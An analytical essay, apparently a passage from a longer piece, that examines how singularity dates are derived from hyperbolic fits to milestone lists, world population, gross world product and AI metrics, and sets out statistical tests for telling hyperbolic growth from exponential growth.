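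Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted hyperbolas to both lists. Following Panov, he divided one by the number of years to the next milestone, which gives a rate in milestones per year. For Modis's list the result was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Panov's list gave almost the same curve, with a constant of 1.886 and a singularity in 2027. Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045, although he called the acceleration exponential, and exponential growth has no singularity date.

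Under the formula, the gap to the next milestone is about half the time left before the singularity date. The gap is about a billion years when two billion years remain, about a thousand years when two thousand remain, and about a century when two hundred remain.

Although the lists cover billions of years, only their last few entries determine the date. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2129 changes the predicted rate at the invention of agriculture, 11,000 years ago, by less than 1%, and the rates at earlier milestones by even less. The 2029 date depends mainly on the five events Modis chose to list after about 1450: the Renaissance, the Industrial Revolution, modern physics and electricity, the discovery of DNA's structure together with the transistor, and the internet together with the human genome.

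One objection is that people remember recent events better and list more of them. Suppose someone writing in 2000 picks about three events for every tenfold step back in time, so three from 100 to 1,000 years ago, three from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, and so on. The gaps between events are then proportional to their age, and the rate follows a hyperbola with a singularity around 2000, even if nothing has accelerated. Modis's list looks much like this, with two to four milestones in every tenfold step from 100 to 10 billion years ago. It has only two events from the last hundred years, which helps explain why the fitted date falls some way after 2000.

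Korotayev's evidence supports a partial reply. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work, and none of Modis's 11 sources is among Panov's 30. Only one event, the origin of life, has about the same name and date in both lists. The similarity between their curves therefore can't come from copying or from one compiler's odd choices.

Two people writing around 2000 can share a bias even if they use different sources, because both look back from the same date. A list of milestones written in 1900 would be a better test. Its singularity date should fall soon after 1900 if the pattern arises because people remember recent events better, and near 2029 if evolution and history really accelerated. Deleting the modern entries from Modis's list wouldn't work, because he chose the older ones looking back from 2000.

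Including other calculations also makes the dates agree less well. Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, gives 2004 for a version named after Panov and the historian Igor Diakonov. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, reports that Australian, Russian and American calculations give dates near the middle of the century.

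Korotayev sees further support in the population date of 2026, because population follows an equation of the same form. Bellina and colleagues consider it a mistake to equate the two patterns, because the hyperbola describes the total number of people but the number of milestones per year. The total number of milestones grows only as the logarithm of 1/τ.

They explain the difference with two models of how new things arise from combinations of old ones. In the first, population grows through pairs, and the number of possible pairs is roughly proportional to the square of the population. In the second, milestones can come from combinations of any size, so each new milestone multiplies the number of possible combinations by a constant factor, and the wait for the next one shrinks by a constant factor too.

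Using the total number of milestones instead of their rate moves the zero crossing by centuries. In 2000, Modis's list had 27 milestones, and the fitted formula gives a rate of about one every 14 years, so the total was growing by 0.26% a year. A straight line extending the latest trend in the reciprocal of the total reaches zero around 2380, compared with 2029 for the reciprocal of the rate.

Korotayev thinks 2029 more likely marks the point after which global evolution begins to slow down, and he doesn't expect the pace of development to rise sharply near that date.

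### Five measures of AI

Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* produced a date of 18 July 2034 from five measures related to AI:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys from an AI model
- the time between releases of leading models
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in the previous twelve months
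- the share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot

The date depends entirely on the number of papers, so correcting three wrong MMLU scores left it unchanged to the millisecond.

Pedersen interprets this to mean that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates, and that the date marks the point where people can no longer make coherent collective decisions about AI. He concedes that much depends on whether excitement among researchers comes before progress or follows it.

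The paper counts support the claim that attention was accelerating, at least as measured by one word. The claim about machines is weaker, because the choice of scales helped to produce the straight lines. MMLU scores and Copilot's share are percentages, so they can't approach infinity however fast the systems improve. Pedersen also took the logarithm of tokens per dollar, because one very cheap model would otherwise have dominated the fit. A straight line on that scale means tokens per dollar multiply by the same factor every year, which most people wouldn't call constant improvement.

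The paper counts also depend on a choice of scale. The number of papers about emergence can rise because the topic is growing or because researchers are publishing more papers on every topic. Dividing by the number of all AI papers would separate the two, but the result would be a percentage, which cannot have a singularity because it cannot exceed 100%.

### When the scale is a convention

Even the distinction between linear and exponential growth can depend on convention, as chess ratings show. Ord explains that the Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A player with ten times the strength of another has ten-to-one odds of winning and, on the usual scale, a rating 400 points higher. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means that their odds against a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially.

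Suppose a program has a rating of 2,500 and gains 50 points a year. Its rating is growing at 2% a year, a rate that falls over time, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow by a third every year. If we extend the reciprocal's current trend in a straight line, it reaches zero after 50 years for the rating and after about three and a half years for the odds. If the scale's zero had been set 1,500 points higher, the rating would be 1,000 and the line would reach zero after 20 years. All these dates are meaningless, because the rating grows linearly and the odds grow exponentially, and neither kind of growth has a singularity.

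Some changes of scale don't affect whether a singularity exists. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. A quantity, its square and its logarithm are similar in this sense, so they either share a singularity date or have none. Elo ratings and odds are also similar to each other, but the percentage of games won is not similar to either because it cannot exceed 100%.

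This helps only a forecaster who knows the true growth law. Someone with a few years of noisy data has to choose a curve, and a simple hyperbola that suits one scale will be wrong on another.

### Choosing a quantity before seeing the date

A forecaster who tries a dozen quantities will probably find one with a striking date. To avoid this, the forecaster should settle the following points in writing before calculating any date.

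1. Identify the feedback and plot the quantity that drives it. If more inventors are supposed to speed up growth, the natural quantity is the number of inventors. The theory should also give the expected exponent, as Korotayev's does for population and output.
2. Decide what an infinite value would mean. For a percentage it means nothing. For the number of tasks per failure it means perfect reliability on those tasks.
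3. Prefer a quantity with a natural zero, such as people, dollars or hours. If the zero is arbitrary, as with Elo ratings, fit the baseline along with the other constants and show how far it moves the date.
4. Choose between a total and a yearly rate, and between raw values and logarithms, and give the reason. Then repeat the fit on the rejected scale, with the exponent free to vary. If the date moves by decades, it came from the choice of scale.
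5. List every quantity in advance and publish all the results, including those with no singularity date. Pedersen did publish his, which is how readers can tell that one series out of five produced the date.
6. Treat quantities that drive one another as one piece of evidence. Population and world output are an example, since much of the growth in output came from the growth in population.

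## How the choice of years moves the date

A forecaster who has settled on a quantity and a fitting method still has to decide which years to use. For world population, the two-point formula gives a different date for each of four pairs of years.

| Years used | Population (billions) | Zero crossing | Time left at the end of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 and 1900 | 0.60 and 1.65 | 2014 | 114 years |
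| 1900 and 1960 | 1.65 and 3.03 | 2032 | 72 years |
| 1960 and 2000 | 3.03 and 6.17 | 2039 | 39 years |
| 2000 and 2026 | 6.17 and 8.3 | 2101 | 75 years |

The populations are rounded estimates, and the last is the figure Popular Science gave for October 2026. On a simple hyperbola, the time left until the singularity date falls by one year every year. Here it fell by 42 years between 1900 and 1960 and by 33 years between 1960 and 2000, then rose by 36 years between 2000 and 2026. Average growth dropped from 1.8% a year in the third window to 1.1% in the fourth.

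Errors in the data could explain some of these shifts. Population estimates for years before 1850 can easily be off by 10%. If there were 10% more people in 1700 than the table lists, the date in the first row moves from 2014 to 2033, and the gap between the first two rows disappears. If there were 10% fewer, the date moves to 1997. Recent figures are much more accurate, and a 1% error in the 2026 population moves the last date by only three years, so the jump from 2039 to 2101 reflects a real change in growth.

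### Nielsen's three straight lines

Nielsen plotted the reciprocal of world population from 10,000 BC to 2015. No single straight line fits the whole record, so he fitted separate lines to three stretches with gaps between them. The zero crossings in this table follow from the constants he gave for each line.

| Years | Growth in population | Zero crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 500 BC | 25-fold | about 103 BC |
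| AD 500 to 1200 | 1.9-fold | AD 2013 |
| AD 1400 to 1950 | 7.3-fold | AD 2037 |

A single line for AD 500 to 2015 crosses zero in 2078, later than either of the shorter AD lines.

Population left the ancient line about 400 years before its singularity date, the medieval line about 800 years before and the modern line nearly 90 years before. Someone in 500 BC with Nielsen's figures would have expected a singularity around 103 BC. Instead, growth slowed from 0.25% a year in 500 BC to 0.07% in AD 500. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years*, finds the same pattern on a longer scale, with three hyperbolic stages in two million years. Each would have reached infinity on a fixed date if it had continued.

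Every break makes the description less impressive. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope. Each of Nielsen's breaks adds four more: a new height, a new slope, and the dates when the gap begins and ends. Counting the end of the last line in 1950, he uses eleven instead of two.

Adding adjustable constants always brings a curve closer to the data, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify them. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for judging this, a break with four extra constants is justified only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by at least 36% when there are 30 independent estimates, or 60% when there are ten. Many figures in ancient population series depend on one another, so the stricter requirement may be more appropriate.

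Independent evidence of a cause makes a break easier to accept. Nielsen lists five disasters for the gap between 1200 and 1400, including the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. Together the five killed about 89 million people, roughly a quarter of the population on his line for 1200. But Yakovenko places the breaks differently, treating growth before 3000 BC as exponential and putting the main modern break near 1700, in the middle of the period covered by Nielsen's last line.

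The medieval period is weak evidence of hyperbolic growth because population did not double. An exponential curve through its endpoints stays within 5% of the hyperbola, too close to tell the two apart using the population estimates. The modern period is much stronger evidence, because an exponential through its endpoints would be 54% above the hyperbola halfway through the period.

Breaks also shorten the record behind the forecast. The date 2037 depends only on the line that starts in 1400, so the previous 11,400 years of data don't support it.

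Nielsen also concludes from his plots that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on population growth. In *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015), he reports the same for output, having looked for takeoffs and found none. However, a reciprocal plot is poor at revealing a modern takeoff because it squeezes recent data so close to zero that even a doubling of the population in 1950 would hardly show.

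### How much of the economic record is inferred

Many forecasters prefer gross world product to population because the capacity to innovate may depend on wealth as well as population size. But before about 1800, the two series contain almost the same information.

Roodman gets his figure of $1.6 billion for output in 10,000 BCE by multiplying a population of 4 million by $400 a year, Maddison's estimate of subsistence income per person. When income per person is constant, output grows at the same rate as population. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so for most of history output growth was mainly population growth.

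The population figures come partly from counts, such as the censuses of ancient China and Rome, and partly from judgement. Many series rely on the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they occasionally made numbers up.

Bradford DeLong's series goes back to one million BC. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, explains that DeLong joined standard estimates of world output to older estimates of population. According to Hanson (2000), DeLong inferred early output from population growth. This risks circularity. If a researcher takes faster population growth as a sign of higher output, later comparing growth with output will partly recover that assumption.

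The earliest part of the record may contain very little independent information. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the population estimates that Kremer used for 10,000 to 400 BC. As far as he could tell, they all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives the best-known explanation of why growth should be hyperbolic. More people produce more ideas, and the resulting technology supports a larger population. Many people can use the same idea at once, so each discovery can benefit the whole population.

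A simple version of the model has three parts. Let P be population and A the level of technology.

1. Output is A · P^α, where α is below 1 because the supply of land is fixed. Extra workers on the same land add less and less.
2. Population grows until output per head falls to a subsistence level, s. Then A · P^α / P = s, so A = s · P^(1−α). For population to grow by 1%, technology must improve by (1 − α)%.
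3. Each person is equally likely to have an idea, and each idea improves technology by a percentage. The growth rate of technology is then hP, where h is a constant.

Together, the last two parts give a population growth rate of hP / (1 − α). This rate is proportional to population, so population follows a simple hyperbola.

The result depends on how easily new ideas follow from old ones. In the more general version that Garfinkel discusses, technology improves by hP^b · A^c a year. Substituting for A gives the feedback exponent

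ε = b − (1 − α)(1 − c)

With b = 1 and c = 1, ε is 1, as before. In Garfinkel's example, c = 0, so existing technology neither helps nor hinders research, and ε is ⅔ if α is ⅔. If ideas become harder to find, c is negative. At c = −2, each time technology doubles, the same number of people make a quarter as much improvement per year. ε is then zero, and population grows exponentially. Garfinkel found that estimating a key constant in Kremer's model from more recent data might remove the hyperbolic growth altogether, so the choice of years affects the theory as well as the fitted curve.

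Kremer tested the model by comparing population with its growth rate. Over the full record, his regressions gave an exponent of about 1, as the simple model predicts. He also compared societies that could not have shared technology with one another. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is valuable because it doesn't depend on a single world series, although few such societies existed.

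Garfinkel uses an invented example to show a weakness of the regression over time. In the example, growth is zero until 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards. The larger populations all come after 1700, so the regression associates larger populations with faster growth and gives an exponent significantly above zero. The growth rate changed only once, but the exponent would also be positive if growth had accelerated steadily for thousands of years. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs to know whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution.

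### Hanson's sequence of phases

Hanson describes world output since two million BC as a sequence of three exponential phases: hunting, farming and industry. He first revised DeLong's series to match newer estimates of prehistoric population. In the simplest version of his model, world output is the sum of three quantities, each with its own constant growth rate. A faster-growing quantity starts out too small to affect the total noticeably, then overtakes the older one and accounts for most of the total's growth. A more flexible version allows the transitions between phases to be smoother or more abrupt.

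The sum of two exponentials can look like a hyperbola while the faster-growing one is overtaking the slower one. Suppose an old sector of size 100 grows by 0.1% a year and a new sector of size 1 grows by 3% a year. The last column gives the date when the reciprocal of the total would reach zero if its latest trend continued in a straight line.

| Year | Total | Growth rate | Zero crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
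| 0 | 101 | 0.13% | year 777 |
| 50 | 110 | 0.22% | year 507 |
| 100 | 131 | 0.55% | year 283 |
| 150 | 206 | 1.4% | year 223 |
| 200 | 526 | 2.3% | year 243 |
| 250 | 1,936 | 2.8% | year 286 |
| 300 | 8,238 | 3.0% | year 334 |

Between years 125 and 200 the total more than triples, while the zero crossing stays between years 223 and 243. A forecaster with rough data from only those years would find that a hyperbola fits well and gives a fairly stable singularity date, even though neither sector ever accelerates and the total is finite at every date.

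On this reading, growth could still jump again, as it has twice before. Hanson concludes that "very large changes are actually to be expected within the next century". Extrapolating from the earlier jumps, he suggests that output in the next phase might double in days or weeks. The evidence for the size and timing of that jump is thin because there have been only two earlier ones.

### Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks

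Roodman wanted to know whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions could be ordinary deviations from one hyperbolic trend. In his model, the growth rate rises with output, and random shocks occur at every moment. A plague that reduces output also slows later growth, and a lucky invention speeds it up, so a small early difference can move the singularity by thousands of years.

He fitted the model to gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and estimated a feedback exponent of about 0.55. He then generated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. In a sample of twenty, one reached infinity by 3000 BCE and others had not by 5000 CE. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the 10,000 histories.

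Roodman's model gives a median singularity date of 1527 when it starts in 10,000 BCE and 2047 when it starts from output in 2019. The 95% confidence range for the later date is 16 years either way. This range covers uncertainty about the median, so individual simulated histories can reach infinity outside it. Neither the range nor Roodman's estimate of a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of avoiding a singularity accounts for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

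The table shows roughly how much the date depends on the years chosen. It uses only Roodman's output figures, which are about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, $741 billion in 1820, $37 trillion in 2000 and $74 trillion in 2019. Each date comes from a smooth curve through two of these points, with an ε of 0.55.

| Years used | Singularity date |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE and 1820 | 2238 |
| 1820 and 2000 | 2024 |
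| 2000 and 2019 | 2060 |
| 10,000 BCE and 2019 | 2052 |

The first three dates move earlier and then later, as they do in the two-sector example. The date for the whole span is close to Roodman's median, but it depends partly on the guess for output in 10,000 BCE. Halving that guess gives 2041, and doubling it gives 2067. The same changes move the first row's date to 2103 or 2443.

Roodman also tested the model on data he had not used to fit it. He fitted it to data up to 1700, simulated output in 1820 and compared the simulations with the actual figure. He repeated this for other years from 1600 to 2019, each time using only earlier data. If the model were right, the 14 actual figures would be spread evenly from the 0th to the 100th percentile of their simulated distributions, with no pattern from one to the next.

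Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's forecast. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the forecasts for those years already included the previous surge. For any three results chosen in advance, the chance of all three being that high is one in a thousand. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. The four results since 1990 were all low because growth had become slower and steadier than the model predicted.

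The fitted curve's errors in recent years matter most for the singularity date. The curve with a singularity in 2047 rises by a factor of about 2.5 between 2000 and 2019, but actual output only doubled. The curve's level of output in 2019 is roughly right, but its growth rate is much too high, so a singularity in 2047 requires growth to speed up sharply.

Roodman argues that the curve has some support in economic theory. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produce one unit of output. If every stock gains one unit over a generation, doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation each stock gains 4 units, tripling from 2 to 6, which multiplies output by 9, to 36. A generation later, output is 1,764. If technology stayed at one unit, output would rise only in proportion to the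 other stocks.

Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of output. The theory therefore supports a hyperbola only if output continues to feed back into technology. In a version with natural resources in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the growing economy uses up resources faster than sunlight replaces them, and explosive growth turns into collapse.

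### What the years before 1500 can show

Garfinkel compares two explanations of modern growth. In Kremer's, growth had been accelerating since farming began. In the other, growth went from slow to fast in a single transition during the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Both explain the modern rise, so the evidence that could distinguish them comes mostly from before 1500 or 1700.

He estimated the feedback exponent from population data beginning in 10,000 BC, adding one later data point at a time. The exponent was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750, although it was significantly below 1. For data ending in 1700, the confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. At the 0.3% annual growth rate that Nielsen's line gives for 1700, an exponent of 0.5 puts the singularity around 2375, while an exponent of zero or less gives no singularity.

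Population estimates cover intervals of very different lengths, so Garfinkel also tried giving longer intervals more weight. The exponent was then significantly above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BC, roughly when farming began. Without that interval, the exponent again became significant only around the Industrial Revolution.

Garfinkel put little trust in any of these results because he considered many of the early figures close to guesses. As an alternative, he looked at studies that count charcoal, human remains and other radiocarbon-dated finds from each period. More finds suggest more people, after a correction for the gradual loss of older remains. In many regions these studies show a short, rapid rise, which researchers often link to intensive farming, followed by level or falling numbers. This looks more like a jump than a steady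 acceleration, but Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the method can't distinguish between the two at all.

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 were too poor to support much. He calculated that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate would have multiplied it by 13,000 over the previous 10,000 years. That is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same rate would have multiplied it by about 100 over the previous 10,000 years, which is plausible. A large enough error in the estimate for AD 1 could therefore remove the apparent acceleration.

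Christiano still preferred a continuous acceleration with random variation. A model with three exponentials has more constants, and he thought it fitted the data after 1500 very badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a neat sum of exponentials. American crops also reached Europe and Asia during this period, an unusual event that allowed population to grow without a matching increase in invention.

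They disagree partly about how to measure the length of the record. Garfinkel weights each estimate equally in one regression and by years in another. Christiano counts doublings, because he expects the wait for the next acceleration to depend on how quickly the economy is doubling. In Roodman's series, the period since 1820 makes up less than 2% of the years but more than 40% of the doublings. Counting doublings therefore gives the recent slowdown much more weight and the supposed stagnation of ancient times much less.

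Roodman's objection was different: much of Garfinkel's argument was against an exponent of exactly 1, but any exponent above zero produces a singularity. Roodman also wanted a clear statement of how the random errors behave, since without one nobody can say how badly the data contradict a model. Garfinkel accepted both criticisms. He said that, with perfect data, he would call early growth consistent with the hyperbolic hypothesis only if the estimated exponent were not significantly below 0.5. His own interval for the years up to 1700 just reaches 0.5.

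Garfinkel gave further reasons for preferring a transition. China had about thirty times as many people as Britain, and many historians consider it similarly advanced, but Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions of the Industrial Revolution. This is surprising in a model where population drives invention. Christiano thought it was a regional accident of the kind that averages out over several centuries, and that China might have industrialised later on its own. Garfinkel found near-agreement among economic historians that China was not heading towards an industrial revolution at the time.

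Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. This ambiguity matters more for explaining past growth than for estimating the chance of another change. Garfinkel thinks that, if growth has jumped twice, an estimate based only on that history should give a better than even chance of at least one more jump. However, the phase model provides no formula for the date of that jump.

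### Why growth stopped accelerating

Davidson uses one theory to explain both why world output accelerated until about the mid-twentieth century and why output per person in the richest countries had by then been growing steadily for decades. For most of history, extra output supported more people, which kept Kremer's loop going. In the modern era, richer families had fewer children, so extra output no longer increased the population.

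The general version of Kremer's model shows how this produces exponential growth. The growth rate of technology is hP^b · A^(c−1). Suppose c is below 1, so that each further percentage improvement needs more research. If population now grows at a fixed rate n, whatever happens to output, technology settles at a constant growth rate of

bn / (1 − c)

With b = 1 and c = 0, technology grows at 1% a year if population does. The same equation for producing ideas gives hyperbolic growth when output determines population and exponential growth otherwise. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, this is why it is unsurprising under such models that growth has not increased since 1880.

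Davidson investigated whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. Roodman's model gives an even chance of reaching that rate by 2043. By Davidson's explanation, such a forecast depends on restarting a feedback that stopped decades ago. This could happen if AI systems could do the work of researchers, because extra output could then pay for more AI systems. Extending the old curve to the 2040s without such a change assumes that the feedback is still operating.

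Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, reaches a similar conclusion from the time the world economy takes to double. On his graph, doubling times shrink only until about 1960. He connects the change to the slowdown in population growth. Machines such as tractors allowed the economy to grow without more workers, but they couldn't invent things, so the extra output no longer produced a matching number of inventors. Like Davidson, he thinks AI might change this, because money could buy AI systems that do research.

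Alexander also claims that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a medieval economist with good data would each have predicted a singularity in the early twenty-first century. Nielsen's line for 10,000 to 500 BC contradicts this, because it crosses zero around 103 BC. Alexander's graph plots time as years before 2020 on a logarithmic axis, which makes old forecasts look more accurate than they were. In 1000 BC, a singularity in 2420 would be only 13% further away than one in 2020, so the two would be almost in the same place on the graph.

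The year of the break depends on the series. American output per person grew steadily from 1870, long before 1960. Total world output kept accelerating for longer, partly because more countries industrialised. Since then, poorer countries such as China have been catching up with richer ones, which has kept world growth higher than growth at the technological frontier. That source of growth will run out as the gap closes.

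More recently, some economists have disputed even the constant growth rate. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital, rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, its growth rate is 2% at first and 1% fifty years later. The yearly gains increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, but Philippon models productivity as a straight line between those dates. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again found strong evidence for constant gains across countries and periods, and reported that professional forecasts follow the same pattern.

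Under additive growth, the zero crossing moves about two years later for every year that passes, twice as fast as under exponential growth. These results concern productivity, so they count against using a hyperbola in total output to forecast productivity today, but they don't rule out such a hyperbola during centuries when population was also accelerating. They resemble Hanson's reading in that occasional jumps separate periods of regular growth, but here growth within each period is slower than exponential.

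### Leaving out the early or the late years

Dropping the years before 1500 hardly affects the population date. Nielsen's modern line, which begins only a century earlier, gives 2037. The remaining data still show the large rise in the growth rate between 1500 and 1950 and the slowdown afterwards. However, they no longer provide evidence that one feedback had operated since the beginning of farming. Kremer's comparison of isolated societies still supports his mechanism, but the world series can no longer be used to tell a long acceleration from a single transition, which was barely possible even with the early figures because of their poor quality.

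Dropping the years after 1950 has the opposite effect. Population then seems to be heading for a singularity in the 2030s, with no sign of a slowdown. The dates of 2078 from Nielsen's longer AD line and 2101 from the last two points in the population table both depend on data from after 1950. Garfinkel's weak result for the years before 1700 and Roodman's surprises in 1820, 1870 and 1913 remain, because those tests used only figures from before 1950. There is still good evidence, then, that a smooth hyperbola does not fit the Industrial Revolution.

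If a forecaster drops both periods, the remaining 450 years contain about two and a half doublings of population. A hyperbola and a transition between two growth rates can both describe that rise, but the hyperbola requires the growth rate to keep increasing after 1950, while the transition allows it to level off. The growth rate increased for a little over a decade and then fell, which is the strongest evidence against the singularity date.

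## How to tell hyperbolic growth from exponential growth

Exponential growth has no singularity, but a straight line fitted to the reciprocals of exponential data still reaches zero at some date, so finding such a date is not evidence that growth is hyperbolic. The best way to detect a false date is to refit the line as new data arrive. If growth is exponential, the date will keep moving later.

### False dates from exponential data

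Suppose x grows at a constant rate r. Its reciprocal shrinks at the same rate, so it falls by r/x a year. If it kept falling by that amount, it would reach zero after

(1/x) ÷ (r/x) = 1/r years

The tangent to the reciprocal curve therefore crosses zero 1/r years ahead, or about 1.4 doubling times, whatever the year or the size of x. For growth of 2% a year, the false singularity was 50 years away in both 1900 and 2000.

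A least-squares line gives an earlier date than the tangent because it is also fitted to older years, when the reciprocal was falling faster. The table shows how many years after the last observation the line crosses zero, for annual data that grow at exactly 2% a year.

| Years of data | Plain line | Line weighted by x² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 38 | 39 |
| 50 | 26 | 29 |
| 75 | 14 | 22 |
| 100 | 3 | 16 |

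With 110 years of data, the plain line reaches zero about a year before the last observation, so the forecaster can at least see that something is wrong. With shorter records, the forecaster has no such clue. With 50 years of data, the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the reciprocals, so it looks like a good fit.

Fitting the curve C/(t* − t)^k to exponential data gives a false singularity date, t*, that depends on the power k. The curve's growth rate is k divided by the time left until t*, so it matches a constant growth rate r when the time left is k/r. At 2% a year, the singularity is 50 years away with k = 1, 100 years with k = 2 and 150 years with k = 3.

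### Refitting as new data arrive

To run the refitting test, the forecaster fits the line to a window of fixed length, such as 50 years, and records the resulting singularity date. The forecaster then repeatedly moves the window forward a few years and refits the line. The test also works on past data if the forecaster ends the windows at a series of earlier years.

On exponential data, moving the window forward multiplies every reciprocal by the same factor. This rescales the fitted line but doesn't change how long after the window it reaches zero, so the false singularity date moves one year later for every year the window moves forward. On a simple hyperbola, all the reciprocals lie on one line, so every window gives the same date.

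If the start of the data stays fixed, the false date moves more slowly. In the table, the plain line's date is always 50 to 53 years after the middle of the data, and the middle moves only half a year for each year added. Extending the record from 50 to 100 years makes the date 27 years later.

A fixed-length window can also give the feedback exponent ε. The tangent to the reciprocal crosses zero 1/g years ahead, where g is the present growth rate. The true time left until the singularity, τ, is 1/(εg), so the tangent crosses zero ετ years ahead. Because τ falls by one each year, the crossing date moves later by 1 − ε years each year. Subtracting this yearly shift from one gives ε.

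| Growth | ε | Movement of the date each year |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than the simple hyperbola | 2 | 1 year earlier |
| Simple hyperbola | 1 | none |
| Weaker feedback | 0.5 | half a year later |
| Exponential | 0 | 1 year later |
| Constant yearly gain | −1 | 2 years later |

The zero crossing for world population moved from 2039 in the 1960–2000 window to 2101 in the 2000–2026 window. The middle of the window moved 33 years and the date moved 62, or 1.9 years for each year of the window's movement. This is close to the rate in the last row of the table, and population gained about 80 million people a year in both periods. Recent population growth has therefore been slower than exponential.

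The test works only if the windows end far enough apart for a shift in the date to stand out from the errors. If two separate windows each give a date with a standard error of 10 years, the difference between the dates has a standard error of about 14 years. A 20-year gap between the windows' ends is therefore too short to distinguish a fixed date from one that moves a year later every year, but a 50-year gap is long enough. Overlapping windows make the dates look more consistent than they are, because two 50-year windows that end one year apart share nearly all their data.

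### Curvature, growth rates and hidden years

A forecaster who can't wait for more data can look for curvature in the reciprocals. If growth is exponential, the reciprocals lie above the fitted line at both ends and below it in the middle. In the example with 50 years of data, the reciprocal is below the line by 4% of its value in the middle and above it by 13% at the end. With 25 years, the largest gap is about 3%, which the usual errors in historical data would hide. To test for curvature formally, the forecaster can add a squared term to the line and check whether its coefficient clearly differs from zero.

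Telling hyperbolic from exponential growth depends more on how much the quantity has grown than on how many years the record covers, and a longer record helps only if it includes more growth. If an exponential and a simple hyperbola start at the same point and end at the same point, F times higher, the exponential is (F + 1)/(2√F) times as high as the hyperbola halfway through the period. The gap is 6% for a doubling, 25% for a fourfold increase and 74% for a tenfold increase.

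A curved reciprocal can rule out the simple hyperbola but not all hyperbolic growth, because a hyperbola with a feedback exponent of 0.5 also has a curved reciprocal. On a plot of growth rate against size with logarithmic scales on both axes, the slope is the feedback exponent, which is 0 for exponential growth and 1 for the simple hyperbola.

Errors in the data can distort this plot because size appears on both axes. If the size estimate at the start of an interval is too low, the growth rate comes out too high. A forecaster who plots that rate against the starting size will see fast growth at small sizes and underestimate the exponent. Using the geometric mean of the starting and final sizes avoids this bias when both estimates have similar errors. The intervals must also be long enough to keep the error in the growth rate small. With 7% errors at both ends, a growth rate over ten years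 has an error of about one percentage point a year, as large as the growth rate of world population today. A single jump in growth, as in Garfinkel's example, can also give a positive slope without any continuing feedback.

A harder test, because it resembles a real forecast, is to hide the most recent years, fit each curve to the earlier data, and compare its predictions with the hidden values. A hyperbola fails outright if its singularity date falls within the hidden years and the quantity stayed finite. Small errors are normal under any model. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew in proportion to how far ahead the forecast was, typically by 2.5% a year. A difference between two curves is therefore informative only where it exceeds the normal error of both.

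The last test compares how well the hyperbola and other curves fit the same data, using the same measure of error and a penalty for extra adjustable constants. The other curves should include an exponential whose growth rate changes once, since two steady growth rates in succession can look like continuous acceleration.

### Information technology since the nineteenth century

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) makes such a comparison for data storage, transmission speed and calculations per second, each with and without adjustment for cost. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. The calculation data start with mechanical calculators and continue through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Each series includes only record-breaking technologies, so it traces the best performance available at the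 time.

The researchers fitted the curve

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

to the logarithms of performance, y. The constant λ is the feedback exponent with its sign reversed. Growth is exponential when λ is 0 and has a singularity when λ is negative. The fit also allowed the error in one record to resemble the errors in nearby records, which makes the test stricter than ordinary regression.

In all six series λ was significantly below zero, so Nagy and colleagues rejected exponential growth. They also plotted the doubling times, which fall in a straight line and reach zero at the singularity date. But the errors in the dates were "much too large to enable any meaningful timing of these singularities".

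They then fitted two rivals without a singularity. One was a piecewise exponential, which changes its growth rate once. The other was Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. To compare the curves they used the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = (number of constants) × log(number of data points) − 2 × log(likelihood)

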